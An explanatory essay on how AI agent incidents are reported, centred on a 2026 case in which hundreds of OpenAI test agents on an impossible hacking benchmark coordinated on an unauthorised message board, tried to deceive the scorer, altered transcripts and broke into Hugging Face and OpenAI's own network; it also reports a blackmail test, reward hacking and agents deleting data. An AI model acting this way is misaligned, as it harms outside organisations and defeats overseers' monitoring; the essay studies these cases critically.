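# How the public tells the story of AI agent incidents, and how both alarm and dismissal distort it

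## What an agent incident is and how accounts of it reach the public

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools to take actions such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages. An agent incident is an event in which an agent's actions caused harm or went beyond what its developers or users meant to allow. Such incidents became regular news in 2026. In July, two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed within ten days of each other that models being tested had broken into outside organisations' systems. Users had already posted accounts of agents that deleted a company database or emptied an inbox.

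Hardly anyone witnesses an AI agent incident. People read about it in a company's post, a news article or a forum thread, and the writer usually saw only part of what happened and had some reason for writing. To judge such an account, a reader needs to know what its terms mean and what the writer could see.

### The basic terms

Some definitions of an incident are broader than others. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) counts only events that directly or indirectly cause harm. For events that could plausibly lead to harm, it uses the term "hazard", which comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. A definition that counts crossed limits as well as harm also includes cases where a barrier failed but nobody happened to be harmed.

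An assistant that sorts and deletes email on its user's behalf is an AI agent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that use tools and interact with their environment "to pursue goals with little to no human oversight". The Associated Press added an entry on the term to its stylebook in May 2026. The entry advises journalists to explain what the technology is being used for, according to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026).

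A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a test from affecting outside systems. A typical one holds a dummy company for the model to attack and has no internet access.

The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working on a task, and people often read it as a record of the model's reasoning. In one Anthropic test, a model wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then wrote that it was in a simulation, and published the package. A chain of thought is useful evidence, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produces the model's actions.

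Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that planned in its chain of thought to skip the tests its code was supposed to pass.

Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. An example would be a model that writes that a company is real but keeps attacking it because it has not finished its exercise. One event rarely proves such a propensity, since a single bad outcome may have many causes.

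### Staged tests, accidents and everyday failures

Coverage tends to run three kinds of event together.

In a staged test, researchers invent the whole situation. Before releasing its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had an agent act as an office assistant and gave it access to a fictional manager's emails. The emails mentioned that the agent might be shut down and that the manager was having an affair. The agent turned to blackmail. The test showed how the model behaves when a scenario pushes it towards a bad choice. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the English chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, calls the test a simulation but puts it first in a list of "real-world cautionary tales", ahead of a hamburger chain's ordering system and a deleted database.

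Sometimes a test reaches real systems by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three such cases. The company had given its Claude models "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access. But a misconfiguration in an environment built by an outside partner, Irregular, gave them access, and they broke into three real organisations. The models caused real harm, although the task was artificial and they ran without the safeguards in the public versions. OpenAI's incident of the same month also began as a test, during which the models being tested attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

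The third kind is failure in ordinary use, where a customer gives an agent a job and loses something. ICAEW describes how Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. She had first tested it on a dummy inbox, but her real one was so much larger that the agent lost the original instruction. The useful questions in cases like hers are mundane ones about permissions, backups and how thoroughly anyone had tested the set-up.

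In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats this case separately from the July ones because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. A misconfigured network therefore cannot explain what the model did.

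### From the log to the public story

The first record of an incident is a log, which software writes automatically. Ezell and colleagues describe a full log as containing the prompts, the web pages and other material the model took in, its chain of thought, its actions and the time of each. The developer, or the firm that runs the agent for its customers, holds the log, and outsiders normally do not see it. Developers want logs for finding faults, but they also have privacy and trade secrets to protect and, according to Ezell and colleagues, poor incentives to share some of what they find. Sometimes no log survives. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing.

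Even a complete log may go unread. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April, but the company found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 test runs. That search missed a fourth incident, from January. The company then expanded the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged. At this scale, another model usually reviews a log before any person does.

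The company or the victim then issues a statement. Anthropic published its post on 30 July, a week after it started looking. It had the transcripts, while the two victims it had managed to reach had noticed nothing and it was still trying to contact the third. The public account of the three break-ins therefore came entirely from the firm whose models had carried them out. Anthropic judged the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). It also listed how its case differed from OpenAI's. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that both firms were preparing stock market listings expected to value each at more than $1 trillion. A firm in that position benefits from a mild interpretation of an incident. However, Anthropic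 voluntarily disclosed embarrassing break-ins that nobody else had detected, which counts in its favour.

In ordinary use, the first account often comes from the victim, who sees much less than an investigator would. The victim has only the damage, whatever was on the screen, and the agent's explanation when asked for one. That explanation is weak evidence because the model composes it afterwards, in reply to a question. When Anthropic's investigators later questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its incident, its replies were inconsistent, and they acknowledged possible harm more readily when the model was told that no outside observer would see them.

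Reporters then work from the statement, quickly and usually without the logs. Nolan's story of 31 July begins by reporting that Anthropic said its models "broke out" of an isolated environment, but Anthropic had written that they went through an open path and that none had deliberately tried to escape. The phrase does fit OpenAI's models, which exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of their sandbox, and it may have carried over from that story. Nolan correctly describes the misconfiguration three paragraphs later. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) mentions the "configuration error" in its first sentence, so there was room to include it earlier. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) calls OpenAI's models "rogue" in its first sentence. That word gets a newsroom attention,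 and Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls it great for clickbait headlines but says it obscures the real issues.

Bloggers, podcasters and forum users then retell the story. Most of them rely on public information, and they gain an audience. Some are careful. Willison (2026), who runs a link blog on software, greeted Anthropic's post on the day it appeared with "It happened again!" and spoke of a pattern, but he also quoted the company's figures and called its incidents less impressive than OpenAI's. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, mentions a far less careful example, a podcaster's essay about three secret AI civilisations rising and falling inside OpenAI, which drew most of a million views in a weekend. Even a dry summary can exaggerate the scale of an incident. ICAEW, summarising a Financial Times report about Amazon's coding agent Kiro, wrote that the agent put Amazon's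 cloud service "out of commission", but a few lines later described the damage as a 13-hour disruption of one system for exploring costs. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and insisted that any developer tool could have caused the same trouble.

Academics, security specialists and journalists publish rebuttals within days or weeks. In October, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* compared the agents to a child who works out a hotel's Wi-Fi password, and criticised reporters for borrowing the humanising language of the companies they cover. These writers also depend mostly on published documents. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, inferred that OpenAI had not restricted its agents from hacking outside servers, citing the wording of a tweet by the company's chief executive. A rebuttal can attract readers just as an alarming story can, and it often supports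 an argument about corporate responsibility that the writer already held. That doesn't make it wrong, but its claims about what an agent did need the same checking as a headline's.

A proper investigation comes last, and many incidents never get one. Anthropic's July post had explained the attacks by saying that Claude believed everything it could reach was part of the exercise. In September the company withdrew much of that explanation. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had leaned towards the simulation story despite considerable evidence against it. It now called the behaviour misaligned and reckless, and wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". By then the milder explanation had been circulating for about six weeks.

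Outside investigators are more independent, but they see only what the company lets them see. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, based its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on six days that two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also admitted that, while drafting the report, it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour.

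### Act, aim and experience

Anthropic's two readings agree on almost everything that happened. A model published a malicious package, which stayed online for about an hour and was installed by 15 real systems. The readings differ on what situation the model believed it was in and what it was willing to do to get the flag. Such claims take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, repeat his example of a chess program. Saying that the program "wants" to protect its queen is a more practical way to predict its next move than describing its circuits, and doesn't commit the speaker to any view of the program's real nature.

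The stance is hard to avoid. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, objects to saying that systems "decide", but a few sentences later writes that a coding agent "decided on its own" to fix a problem. The agent was working for PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. The case shows that an account can describe an incident at three levels.

The act is what the system did. The PocketOS agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the firm's live database. Logs and the cloud provider's records can show that the agent did this.

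The aim is what the behaviour was directed at. In Brinsa's account, it was getting past a credential problem. Evidence about aims comes from the task, the chain of thought and, best of all, whether the behaviour changes when the circumstances do. An agent can have an aim in this sense without having an inner life. Ezell and colleagues likewise sort agents' failures into errors of observation, understanding, decision and execution, and state that they assume no human-like mental state.

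Experience is what the system felt, if it felt anything. ICAEW reports that when the PocketOS founder asked the agent for an explanation, it swore and wrote "I violated every principle I was given". The temptation to read this as remorse is an example of the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because its output reads like a person's. We can't tell from logs whether the agent felt anything when it wrote those words. There is no agreed theory of consciousness to apply, and Freire and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was a 1 per cent chance that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024. They also stress that crediting a system with agency does not imply crediting it with experience.

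Public accounts go wrong in two ways. Over-attribution is crediting an agent with more intention, independence or feeling than the evidence supports. Reflexive dismissal is denying, on general grounds and without considering the evidence, that an incident matters, so the term doesn't cover a sceptic who argues from the logs. Both mistakes usually involve treating support for one claim as if it settled another. A writer may establish what an agent did and then report a motive or a mood as though the same log had shown it. Another may argue, perhaps rightly, that software has no feelings, and treat that as settling whether the agent got into a stranger's database and would do it again.

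## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, from the logs to the headlines

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The public learned about it in stages over the next seven weeks, as accounts changed of how many agents were involved, what they seemed to be trying to do, and when the trouble began. The fullest record of the agents' behaviour is the report that METR published on 26 August with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and reporters covering the story in July had nothing comparable to work from.

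### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with one specified flaw, which the agent has to use to capture a hidden flag. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible, because it is often hard to tell in advance what an attacker could do with a given flaw. The ExploitGym paper estimates that in 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs, the specified flaw can't be used to capture the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each was supposed to work alone, and some had a large enough budget to run for days.

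Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Many tried the service OpenAI provided for installing software packages, where they found traces of other agents. Late on 8 July, one agent left a note there asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

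Within hours of the first note, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They kept going because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so an agent could have received full marks by handing in its flag. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked. They also tried to deceive it, and in the process altered small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators later read.

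The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might contain clues about the scorer. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The tags overlap. Sixty-six showed a broader interest in obtaining infrastructure or credentials, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Many had no clear idea of how the attack would help them but expected to find something useful. METR did not have time to check the tags carefully, so they support only the tentative conclusion that the main aim was to understand the scorer.

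In their chains of thought, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that hacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but the agent didn't do so in any of them.

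Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### How far to trust this record

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and their understanding changed each time they went back. During the first two visits, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third, they learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that had been assigning work to hundreds of others. That was a lot to miss in four days with the data, and they deserve credit for admitting it.

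OpenAI had the right to redact the report and limited METR to thirty verbatim snippets of chain of thought, although the investigators' private draft had contained more than 100. The other snippets are paraphrased, and in several of them the label "[Excitement]" replaces the agent's own words. Readers cannot tell whether the label stands for an exclamation mark or a paragraph of capitals. METR states that, apart from the places it marks, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

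A more serious weakness is that AI did most of the reading. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long for a person to read in the time available, so they relied mainly on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that nobody caught for some time, and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR warns that this may have made the agents in the incident look better coordinated or more innocently motivated than they were. METR noticed no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but isn't confident it would have. The findings on motives depend heavily on Sol's reading, while the size of the message board is better established because OpenAI supplied a copy of its contents.

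Nearly all of the report's evidence dates from 7 to 13 July. The investigators had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also couldn't rerun the scenario to find out which conditions mattered, because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from use.

### July: an agent, then some models

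Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public account on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to "an autonomous AI agent system" and counted more than 17,000 recorded events. The company didn't know which model was behind the attack, but guessed that it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open one with no restrictions. It also informed the police. Both guesses imply an outside attacker and leave out the possibility of a test gone wrong at a respectable company. The post already used the word "swarm", but for short-lived sandboxes and automated actions, not for a society of agents. Readers commenting on the post compared the incident to the Terminator films, and one called it "Literally the plot of terminator 2".

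News coverage described the system as a single agent. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) appeared on 20 July and described one of the first documented cases of "an AI agent driving a cyberattack". This was a reasonable summary given what Hugging Face had published. The company could see commands arriving on its servers but had no way to count the agents sending them.

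On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It did not say how many agents were involved, though it could have counted them, at least in principle. It also did not mention that the agents had communicated with one another. The company wrote that "all evidence suggests" the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". It said they had gone to extreme lengths "to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" and had broken in to obtain test solutions.

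"Hyperfocused" describes a person's state of mind, and here it made the event sound smaller, as if the agents had just been too diligent. The account of their aim had some basis, since 89 of METR's 100 agents did show an interest in solutions or earlier attempts. But by leaving out the scorer, it also left out the fact that the agents already had their answers. OpenAI did describe its findings as preliminary, but it had linked its agents to the break-in only the day before, which was too soon to know what "all evidence" suggested.

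Some outlets reported this soberly. PYMNTS's headline, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, gives the actor, the act and the setting, and has not needed correcting since. Others used stronger language. On 29 July, Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) described "the agent that escaped its sandbox". It also called the system "rogue", in quotation marks, although the OpenAI post it was summarising does not contain the word.

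The same article made the agent sound scarier than OpenAI's account supported, but it also made the incident sound more isolated. Malwarebytes reported that the company had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents. OpenAI had actually written on 28 July that it had identified no other activity *at that level of severity or scale*. The same update disclosed similar behaviour on a smaller scale: its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services during the incident, and into a few more during other evaluations.

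eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* did better on the other accounts but kept the single agent, which it credited with roughly 17,600 actions. That figure became the standard measure of the incident for a while. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, opened with it too, and then argued that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI". Dubach was right to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. But an alarmed headline and a sceptical essay were both relying on a number from the victim's side of the attack. It covered none of the activity on the message board, and divided among 700 agents it comes to about 25 actions each.

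A reporter for Fortune (2026) conveyed the mood of that week, before the message board became part of the story. The reporter described riding an underground train with a printout of Hugging Face's 23-page report and thinking of it as a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel".

### August: the message board and the missing months

The board became public in early August, around the time of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 8 August the blogger Reece (2026) quoted a passage from Simon Willison's recap of the affair. In it, an agent lacked a file that somebody had forgotten to include, so it left a note asking whether any other agent had it, and more agents then found the note and began to write back. Reece commented "We are so doomed" and added a joking emoji, though the exchange he quoted began with a mundane mistake.

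OpenAI and METR both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) moved the start of the story back two months, to that first note, written on 12 May during a training run. By late May agents had found a way onto the internet, and an internal team at OpenAI had noticed both the message board activity and the forbidden internet access, but the people who handled the next stage did not hear about it. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the package service. The security team accidentally erased the board when it rebuilt the service, and OpenAI restarted its tests without understanding what it had erased. Agents had a new board running by 8 July.

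The known timeline also grew longer. From 13 to 19 July, after Hugging Face had shut them out, agents worked their way into OpenAI's own research network and gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters. An alert finally exposed them on 19 July. OpenAI had written in its first statement that its security team discovered the activity internally. That was true, but the discovery came three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in and more than seven weeks after OpenAI staff saw the first signs.

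OpenAI was also more open about the causes than it had been in July. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. Agents had probably picked up the habit of contacting other agents from exercises in which OpenAI taught models to work together. The company had not applied the safeguards that protect its public products, and it calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It called the incident a "warning shot". A company that says this about its own failure is more credible than one that plays it down, but the phrase also directs attention to the next incident and away from the decisions that led to this one.

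The two reports agree on most things, but OpenAI counts 14 Hugging Face credentials that an agent found and shared on 10 July, while METR mentions two working ones. They also differ on how often agents refused to take part. OpenAI writes that "some agents" had "walked away" from the collective, and quotes two that, in their chains of thought, called the hacking unethical or something they should not do. METR describes a single agent that declined entirely, and concludes that ethical concerns only rarely limited what agents did. Refusals did happen, but METR's emphasis gives the better overall picture, because over 90 per cent of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in.

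Fortune kept "rogue" in the headline of its report on the two documents, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), and wrote under a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive that the agents had escaped the company's "control". In July, "escaped" had mostly meant getting out of a sandbox, which an investigator can check. "Control" is much vaguer. OpenAI did fail to notice what its agents were doing for long stretches, but they were running as part of its tests throughout, and it began shutting those tests down once it understood what was happening.

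### Patel's three civilizations

Most people who know the incident as a story know it from Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers. He published his essay "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations" on the weekend after the reports came out. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* describes the essay as a supposedly plain-English account that renames two important agents Philip and Alexander, after the kings of Macedon. The essay's three civilizations probably correspond to the board that OpenAI erased in early July, the one behind the Hugging Face attack, and the later agents that found the remains of the erased board and broke into OpenAI's network.

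METR's report is long and full of machine-generated names and abbreviations, and few people outside the field would have finished it. Patel's essay identified what July's coverage had missed, that many agents had cooperated over days on a scheme to beat a scorer. He called the attack on Hugging Face "one rather extreme branch of this larger scheme", in a passage that Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 471*. That description matches METR's account and is closer to the truth than OpenAI's first statement.

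He added mostly feeling and character. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* picked out "brave comrades", "kamikaze watchers" and an agent "delighted" by its "underground brotherhood". Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, objected to "giddy with excitement" and would have preferred something like an air crash report. Other critics complained that this language took attention away from OpenAI's staff and the pressures on them.

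Patel answered in an addendum, quoted by Gizmodo, that after reading the agents' messages he found anthropomorphic language "entirely natural and appropriate". He said that if he met an alien species that behaved like this, he would not hesitate to call its collective a civilization. He saw no value in refusing to use "the language of intention, motivation, and collaboration" for behaviour that he thought made no sense without it.

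He is largely right on that last point. One agent assigned work to others, and they reported back to it. A description of this that avoided words for aims would soon become hard to follow. Alex Mallen, a Redwood researcher who helped Patel with the essay but had no part in the investigation, told Axios much the same. But the argument doesn't justify "delighted" or "giddy", which describe feelings rather than intentions or collaboration. It also does little to justify "civilization", a word Patel chose himself, although he points out that the agents called themselves a "collective" and a "swarm".

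It was also the word that spread. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) called the comparison "compelling because it was understandable", and explained that ancient civilizations are known for conquering, and that if the agents are Romans, humans are the barbarians. But the agents were trying to pass a test, which doesn't imply any interest in conquest, so a reader who worries about conquest is responding to the metaphor. When the technology newsletter Platformer discussed whether a swarm of agents could take over an AI company, it presented METR's findings through Patel's post.

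There is a serious case for that worry. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on her blog that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and Clark reprinted the remark. Her opinion deserves weight because few people have seen as much of the evidence. But it is a forecast about future models, and the report she co-wrote left the question of worse behaviour out of its scope. Readers who saw the quotation next to the report's figures could easily mistake it for a finding.

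Cotra later went through the events with the podcaster, Patel, in *Ajeya Cotra*. Patel starts to describe the agents as "consciously thinking", remarks that people won't like the word, and accepts her substitute, "actively reasoning". That small correction would have helped the essay considerably. He also admits he had missed that some agents with solvable tasks were taking part too.

### Five claims and the evidence for them

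The table sets five of the most repeated claims against the record at the levels of act, aim and experience.

| Claim | Act | Aim | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents "escaped" (Malwarebytes, Forlini) | True of the sandbox. They reached the internet and other firms' servers through flaws nobody had known about. | To get material for beating the test. Getting free of OpenAI is not among the motives that METR tagged. | No evidence of a wish for freedom. |
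| They built a "secret message board" (Axios) | The board existed and nobody had authorised it. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of an earlier one in May. | To get help and share ways of cheating. METR found little reasoning about hiding from people. | The claim implies none. |
| They made "sacrifices" (Patel's essay, Clark) | Some ran experiments that could ruin their own task. Many had little to lose. | To help other agents, sometimes under pressure from them. | No evidence of fear or loss. |
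| They formed a "civilization" (Patel's essay) | They had coordinators, mailboxes and rules for shared tools, and often got in each other's way. | A shared and narrow one, to beat a scorer. | The word suggests a common life, for which there is no evidence. |
| They were "giddy with excitement" (Patel's essay) | They wrote things like "OH MY GOD!" on finding the board. | They usually went on to use it. | Unknown. The exclamation is text, and fits either answer. |

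The claim that the board was "secret" is the one people are least likely to question, and it is only half right. The people in charge didn't know about the board, but the agents made little effort to hide it. Cotra told Patel that the agents "barely even thought about humans", and she counted this among the more comforting aspects of the case. It also suggests that the monitoring was poor, because the agents coordinated for days without trying to hide and nobody in charge noticed.

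"Civilization" is too grand a word for what the agents developed on the board; "organisation" would cover it. In only about four days, they invented personal mailboxes, a system of holds and vetoes, and a way of signing messages to prevent impersonation. These customs worked unevenly. METR describes an agent that announced a risky step, allowed the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. OpenAI quotes another agent's complaint that one of the others kept blocking a shared queue and had ignored its requests to pause.

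The September Axios piece that listed Patel's phrases also said that all 1,200 agents hacked Hugging Face. METR puts the number at about 700, and the other 500 were on the board but didn't join the attack. Coverage in July had erred in the other direction, reporting one agent when there were hundreds.

The agents themselves were the first to use the word "sacrifice". To learn how the scorer worked, some of them ran experiments that were likely to spoil their own chances and could help only other agents. METR calls these "self-risking experiments". Patel wrote that agents had strategically sacrificed themselves for the good of the collective. Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote of "selflessness" and "enlightened self-sacrifice", and said this made the agents "a scary foe".

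Writers left out the circumstances as they retold the story. Many of the volunteers had already seen their flag by the wrong route and expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did. Others were near the end of their budget and about to stop anyway. Axios quoted one agent's log as "Sacrifice rational." In METR's report, the sentence before it is "Our own utility maybe already near zero," which shows that the agent had reasoned it was giving up very little. The behaviour still isn't trivial, because the agent had a large budget left and agreed only after other agents had pressed it. Agents did act for the benefit of others, and METR believes that this let them achieve things together that no single agent could have managed.

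But the altruism was "not absolute", Cotra told Patel. Agents tended to accept a cost to themselves when the benefit to the others was large and to refuse when it was small. The agent that had first proposed one series of these experiments was due to run a more ambitious version itself. It estimated the risk to its own task at more than 10 per cent, decided the result wasn't worth it, and removed the experiment minutes before handing in its answer. Patel joked that it would be the villain in an AI *Saving Private Ryan*.

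## How coverage comes to credit agents with too much

Patel had real messages to work from, in which the agents wrote about sacrifice, but many reports credit an AI with a mind on weaker evidence. People readily see minds even in things far simpler than a language model, and news writing often encourages this. Agents apologise when someone asks them to, and reporters quote the apology as an admission. In a few famous cases, a person wrote the alarming words, or the event never happened.

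### Why people see minds in machines

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published an account of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's remarks. The program looked for keywords in the user's sentence and applied a rule attached to each one. If someone typed "my boyfriend made me come here", it swapped the pronouns and replied "your boyfriend made you come here". If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "please go on". Weizenbaum reported that some users were still very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

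Joseph Weizenbaum expected people to stop crediting ELIZA with understanding once they learned how it worked. When a program is explained, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away". Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he was less hopeful. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months and must have known what it was, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". That seems harsh on the secretary, who may just have wanted privacy. But his broader observation that people read too much into simple programs has held up, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter discussed it in 1995 as the "ELIZA effect".

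People can see intentions in moving objects even when no words suggest them. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a box with a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened, and only one described the film in purely geometric terms. Most of the others told a story about characters who chase, fight and hide, often with the large triangle as a bully.

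The triangles had no goals, but an agent's behaviour usually is directed at something, so a reader who sees an aim in an incident report may well be right. However, the reader would probably see an aim even if there were none, so the impression isn't evidence of one.

In *On Seeing Human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of why people anthropomorphise more at some times than at others. They argued that people know more about human minds than about anything else that acts, so people first explain behaviour in human terms and revise that explanation only if they have another available. They also argued that people anthropomorphise more when they badly want to understand and predict something, and when they lack human company. Waytz and colleagues later found that people credited unpredictable devices with more of a mind than predictable ones.

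The theory fits agent incidents well, except that loneliness probably has little to do with how people read the news. Most readers know little about how an agent works. Routine work such as renaming files doesn't make them wonder what an agent wants, and they hear about one only when it has done something unexpected and possibly dangerous.

### How often the news uses human terms

Three groups of researchers have counted how often news writing describes AI as if it were human. Their results look contradictory, mainly because they counted different things.

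Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, measured how far a sentence treats a technology as a person. They hide the name of the technology and have a language model, RoBERTa, predict which pronoun belongs in the gap. If "he" or "she" fits well, the rest of the sentence resembles sentences about people. The score of a sentence *s* is

A(s) = log [ P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns) ]

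where P is the total probability that RoBERTa gives to each group of pronouns. A score of 0 means that both groups are equally likely. A score of 1 means that the human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely, because the logarithm is a natural one. The method needs no list of suspicious words, so it can pick up phrases that nobody thought to look for.

Cheng and colleagues applied this measure to about 600,000 abstracts of computer science and statistics papers, and to the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news articles that cited such papers. The headlines scored higher than the abstracts, both overall and in each of the ten largest research fields. Still, headlines don't usually present AI as a person. In a random sample of the sentences, the average score was −3.28, which makes "it" about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she". The headlines' scores also didn't rise significantly over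 the years, although the abstracts' scores did.

A sentence can score high even when it denies that models have minds, which matters for anyone using the score to judge journalists. One high-scoring example begins "Large language models don't actually think". Thinking is something people do, so the sentence still resembles one about a person.

For *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (2025), Shardlow, Williams and colleagues had three students label every sentence that made a claim, and an academic reviewed their labels. A sentence was "explicit" if it used a phrase like "the model understands", and "ambiguous" if a specialist would read the phrase as a technical term but a lay reader might not, as with "the model learnt". By this standard, 88 per cent of news articles contained at least one anthropomorphic sentence. The paper's summary gives 74 per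 cent for research abstracts, but its counts give 64 per cent (386 of 603).

The 88 per cent represents 43 of 49 articles, all published by the BBC, the *New York Times* and the technology site The Register in two months of 2023. An article needed only one anthropomorphic sentence to count, and the articles had more chances to qualify because they contained about 15 claims each, compared with about six in each abstract. The share of claims that were anthropomorphic was nearly the same, at 24 per cent in the news and 23 per cent in the research abstracts. The news did use stronger wording, with 7.3 per cent of its claims explicitly anthropomorphic, compared with 2.9 per cent in the abstracts. Almost half of the news articles contained explicit wording of this kind.

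According to Draisey (2026), in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*, Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University and two colleagues searched more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries. They looked for "AI" or "ChatGPT" together with mental verbs such as "needs", "learns", "means" and "understands". They found few of these pairings, fewer than earlier research had led them to expect, and many were harmless in context. For example, saying that AI needs something may no more imply desire than saying that a car does. Aune told Draisey that the result was "the exact opposite" of what she had expected.

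So studies will report a higher figure if they count articles that contain any human term than if they count how often a particular verb follows a particular noun. Even methods meant to measure the same thing don't agree well. When Shardlow and colleagues ran AnthroScore on their labelled research abstracts, its scores correlated at only 0.19 with the human labels, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Verwilghen's (2025) master's thesis on AI news, *When Algorithms 'Think'*, found that AnthroScore picked up subtle and metaphorical cases, while a grammar-based method picked up sentences in which the AI actively does something.

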